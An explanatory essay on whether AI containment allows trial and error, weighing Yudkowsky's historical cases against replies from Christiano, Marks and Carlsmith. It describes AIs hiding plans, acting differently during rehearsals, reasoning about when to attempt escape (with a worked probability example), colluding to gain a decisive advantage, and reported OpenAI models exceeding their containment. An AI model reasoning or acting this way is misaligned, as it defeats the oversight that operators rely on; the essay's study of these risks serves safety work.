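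A critical try is different from a deadline, and a commenter on *Irretrievability* explained the difference using an asteroid heading for Earth. If people can send up several missions before it arrives, they can learn from a failed one, and the asteroid only sets a deadline. If they build a shield close to the Earth, they can't see how well it works until the asteroid hits it, and having plenty of time to build it would not give them a second try.

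By 2026 Yudkowsky thought that many people working on AI safety had misread the argument as a claim that experiments are useless. He responds in the new essay with three historical cases.

The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for about six years when its battery began to wear out. Its designers had foreseen that something might need fixing, so they had made it possible to send new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to change how the battery discharged. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections, and nobody regained contact.

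OpenAI's automatic shutdown also failed when the company needed it in September, but people could still stop the job in another way, whereas NASA had nobody on Mars to turn the antenna back. Under the new rule, output stops if the central system breaks down, so losing the means of control now stops the job.

Yudkowsky's next case is the Mars Observer, which had an $813 million budget and drew on well-understood physics and the experience of earlier probes. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines during 11 months in space, then exploded as the craft prepared to use its engine. A test in a vacuum chamber on Earth would not have reproduced those 11 months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky concludes that no statistical guarantee from ground tests could have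 covered the flight, because the conditions were different.

The last case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 in response to the First World War. French commanders expected the forested Ardennes to hold up a German attack for at least three days and more likely a week, giving them time to bring up troops. Germany came through the forest faster than that in May 1940, and France fell within weeks, with no chance to build the line differently.

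France had many chances to fight individual German units, and losing one soldier didn't lose the war. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to conclude that France therefore had many chances at the war as a whole. He compares France to a company that can redesign its shoes many times but will run out of money only once. By the same reasoning, a laboratory could recover from hundreds of small containment failures and still face one that nobody recovers from.

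Yudkowsky says that NASA learned from its earlier probes, and that without them the Mars Observer might have failed sooner. But he thinks people won't learn enough from safe experiments to succeed in the dangerous case, because the experiments can involve only AIs that are unable to kill everyone, and such an AI will know this if it reasons correctly.

Yudkowsky chose the three cases because something went wrong in each, so they don't show how likely that failure is. Viking 1, NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, landed safely and could be used just as well to argue the opposite. Yudkowsky agrees that careful engineers sometimes succeed with a single try, but he thinks they do so by attempting only what science already gives them strong reason to think will work. Aerospace engineers understood in principle how a probe could reach Mars. If someone asked them to design a contagious virus that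 stopped ageing, they would refuse, because nobody knows how one would work. Yudkowsky puts a safe superintelligence in the same category as the virus.

That is a stronger argument than the historical cases, because it gives a reason AI might be harder than spaceflight. It also depends on how well people understand AI when they make the attempt, and that understanding could improve.

### Replies about learning from experiments

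In his reply to the 2022 list, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that people will be able to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. He accused Yudkowsky of often switching between claiming that people must succeed on the first critical try and claiming that they can learn nothing useful before it. *Irretrievability* rejects the second claim, so the dispute is now mainly about how much people can learn before that try.

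Some readers of the essay made the same point. One thought the disagreement was about how much of what we learn from weaker AIs applies to stronger ones, and that nothing in the essay settled it. Historical cases can show that lessons sometimes fail to transfer, but how much transfers between two generations of AI depends on the AIs.

Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, suggested that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it. People would then catch some early attempts and could study them. OpenAI's incidents offer some support for this, because the models went outside their limits while the company could still detect and stop them. But OpenAI described the September model as working on a search task. Being able to catch a model that breaks out because this helps with its task is little evidence that people could catch one that is hiding long-term plans.

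Yudkowsky had considered early warning signs in 2022. At some level of ability, AIs would start deliberately looking safer than they are. If this behaviour appeared about halfway through the list of problems that a superintelligence will have, around half the problems would first appear in AIs that could already hide things. Researchers could try to bring those later problems out early in weaker AIs, but for that to work, they would have to guess in advance what the problems were, reproduce them realistically, and find solutions that still worked on the stronger AI.

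Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that critical tries are common. Drinking from a new bottle of water is one, because if the bottle contained a deadly poison, the drinker could not learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this because the bottle is almost certainly safe. Having only one try is therefore dangerous only when there is also a real chance of failure.

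People also sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first try, and Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example. Engineers usually manage this by practising in similar situations where less is at stake, until they have good reason to expect success. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew their lander to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface and came back, so only the last part of the descent was new.

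Unlike the Moon during Apollo 10, however, a waiting AI would behave differently because it was in a rehearsal, so an equally careful series of rehearsals could give a much worse idea of the real attempt. Carlsmith recognises this, and he thinks the main worry behind the phrase "first critical try" is that people can't learn enough in lower-stakes conditions. He singles out the possibility that AIs will actively work against such attempts to learn. His reply shows that having only one try doesn't have to mean failure, but it doesn't solve the problem of the waiting AI.

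### What the attacker risks

Another commenter on *Irretrievability* pointed out that the attacker in a war has only one chance too. Germany could not have restarted the campaign of 1940 if its columns had got stuck in the Ardennes, but its plan worked. Having only one try can't by itself favour either side when both are limited to one.

An AI may face the same difficulty. If it tries to escape and fails, its operators may switch it off, retrain it or tighten its containment. They can also make waiting costly. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of escaping now and would have a 90% chance in a year, but there is also a 90% chance that its operators will have replaced it by then. If it waits, its chance of escaping is

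0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

which is slightly less than the 10% it has today. An AI that cared only about its own escape would try now, and the operators would probably catch it and learn something. But if it expected its successor to want the same things, it could leave the attempt to the successor, and replacing it would no longer put it under pressure.

The attacker also has the advantage of choosing when to act. Germany picked the date and place of its attack, while France had to be ready everywhere. An AI that can tell when its chances are good has a similar advantage over operators who must always be ready. Regular surprise inspections, or changes to the defences that the AI can't foresee, would reduce that advantage.

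Commenters also disputed the history of the Maginot Line. The fortifications on the German border mostly held, and one of their purposes was to make Germany attack through Belgium, where the French planned to meet it. France sent its best mobile forces into Belgium and left weaker divisions behind the Ardennes. On this account, the line served its purpose and France lost because it put its army in the wrong place.

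The corrected history changes the lesson for containment, but the new lesson is no better for the operators. A plan can fail elsewhere even when one defence works perfectly, so testing the forts more thoroughly would not have saved France. Yudkowsky mentions French war games before the invasion which suggested that Germany could come through the Ardennes. These were a better trial because they resembled the real case closely enough to reveal the weakness, but the army's leaders ignored the results.

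### Whether people can avoid a critical try

People can learn from a failure they survive, so one way to keep trial and error going is to make sure that no single failure is fatal. To see whether this is possible, Carlsmith asks when AIs would have a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Once AIs have it, people depend on what the AIs choose to do, because the AIs' limits no longer protect them. Carlsmith distinguishes four ways AIs could gain this advantage.

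| Type of advantage | Who would have to act for humans to lose | How hard Carlsmith thinks it is to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI on its own | Possible if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with each AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs that are able to work together and do so | Harder, because people may need some AIs to hold others in check |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs that seek power within a short time, without working together | Harder still, because stopping AIs from communicating isn't enough |
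| Long-term correlation | Several AIs that seek power over a longer time, without working together | Easier than over a short time, because people have longer to notice and correct each case |

If no AI ever has a unilateral advantage, one AI's attempt to take over is a survivable failure, like the incidents at OpenAI but larger. People could then study what went wrong and improve their defences before the next attempt. Carlsmith thinks it is worth trying to prevent any AI from gaining such an advantage, for example by spreading power widely and improving defensive technology.

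But people might need AIs to provide those defences. Stopping a superintelligent hacker may require another superintelligence to run the security, and if all the AI defenders joined the hacker, humans would lose. Carlsmith suggests making such cooperation harder by limiting the channels AIs can use to communicate without supervision. He also suggests relying more on tools that aren't AI agents and whose workings people can verify.

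Correlation is harder to prevent because the AIs don't have to agree to act together. A war or natural disaster could give many of them a good opportunity at once. One AI's attempt could also lead others to join in, if they saw it and decided that was better than being left behind. Testing AIs one at a time would miss this, since each might behave well as long as the others did.

*Irretrievability* compares plans of this kind to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold it up but don't make it weightless. If the plan to have AIs restrain each other fails, everyone may die, with no chance to try again. Yudkowsky also expects superintelligences to reach an agreement that leaves humans out.

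The comparison is fair, but people fly safely every day in aeroplanes that would fall without their wings. Their safety depends on how often the wings fail, which engineers can find out by bending wings on the ground until they break. A laboratory could also test whether one AI reports another that breaks the rules. But if the AIs are waiting for a chance to act together, the laboratory may learn as little as it would from testing a single AI that was waiting for its chance.

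People may not know when a critical try is happening. Carlsmith notes that getting through one doesn't end the danger, because someone may then build a stronger AI with the same kind of advantage.

### Whether people can react in time

Another commenter on the essay described its three historical cases as races between how fast a system goes off course and how fast people can correct it. Viking 1 lost its only channel for corrections. No sensor on the Mars Observer showed that vapour was building up. France expected the Germans to advance more slowly and its own troops to arrive sooner.

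On this view, whether a failure ends the series depends partly on how quickly the defenders respond. OpenAI took between two and a half and three hours to detect and stop the September job, which was fast enough for what the model did. If the model had needed only an hour to do something irreversible, the same response would have come too late. Laboratories can measure and shorten their response times without knowing how intelligent an AI will become, but they can't measure how long a future AI will need to do something irreversible.

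People also have to notice a slow disaster to benefit from the extra time. The vapour on the Mars Observer had 11 months to build up, and the explosion still came as a surprise. An AI that spent months preparing an escape without setting off an alarm would likewise surprise its operators.

### How far the results carry over

AI companies already have to apply results from safe trials in more dangerous conditions. At OpenAI, a model moves from sealed research environments to use by employees, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, because the company then relies less on isolation and more on the model's good behaviour. Before the move, OpenAI tests the model by replaying records of real internal programming work. This makes the tests more like actual use, which helps more than repeating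 the same artificial test many more times.

Even so, a recorded task may lack some of what a live one has, and each new model may differ from the last in ways that earlier trials could not reveal. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives this difference between models as one reason it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Unlike a larger airliner, a larger AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked.

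Laboratories can at least test how well results from older models carry over to new ones. Before trying a new model, they could use the earlier trials to forecast the result, then compare the forecast with what happens. If the forecasts proved accurate over several generations, laboratories would have some reason to trust the next forecast. AISI's experience so far is a reason for doubt, since its hardest network held out for much less time than AISI had expected.

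Even a good record of forecasts would cover only AIs whose escape people could survive. The first AI able to win against people would be unlike any in that record. If its behaviour depended on whether it could win, forecasting that had worked for the earlier AIs might fail for this one, when people could no longer correct an error.

The objection that containment allows no repeated trials is therefore too strong. OpenAI had two containment failures within three months, corrected the faults it found and used its own models to look for more. Trial and error works for AIs whose failures people can notice and survive, as long as the trials resemble the conditions of actual use. For an AI that could prevent any further attempt, it works only if the results of earlier trials carry over, and a laboratory needs evidence for that other than another series of trials without failures.
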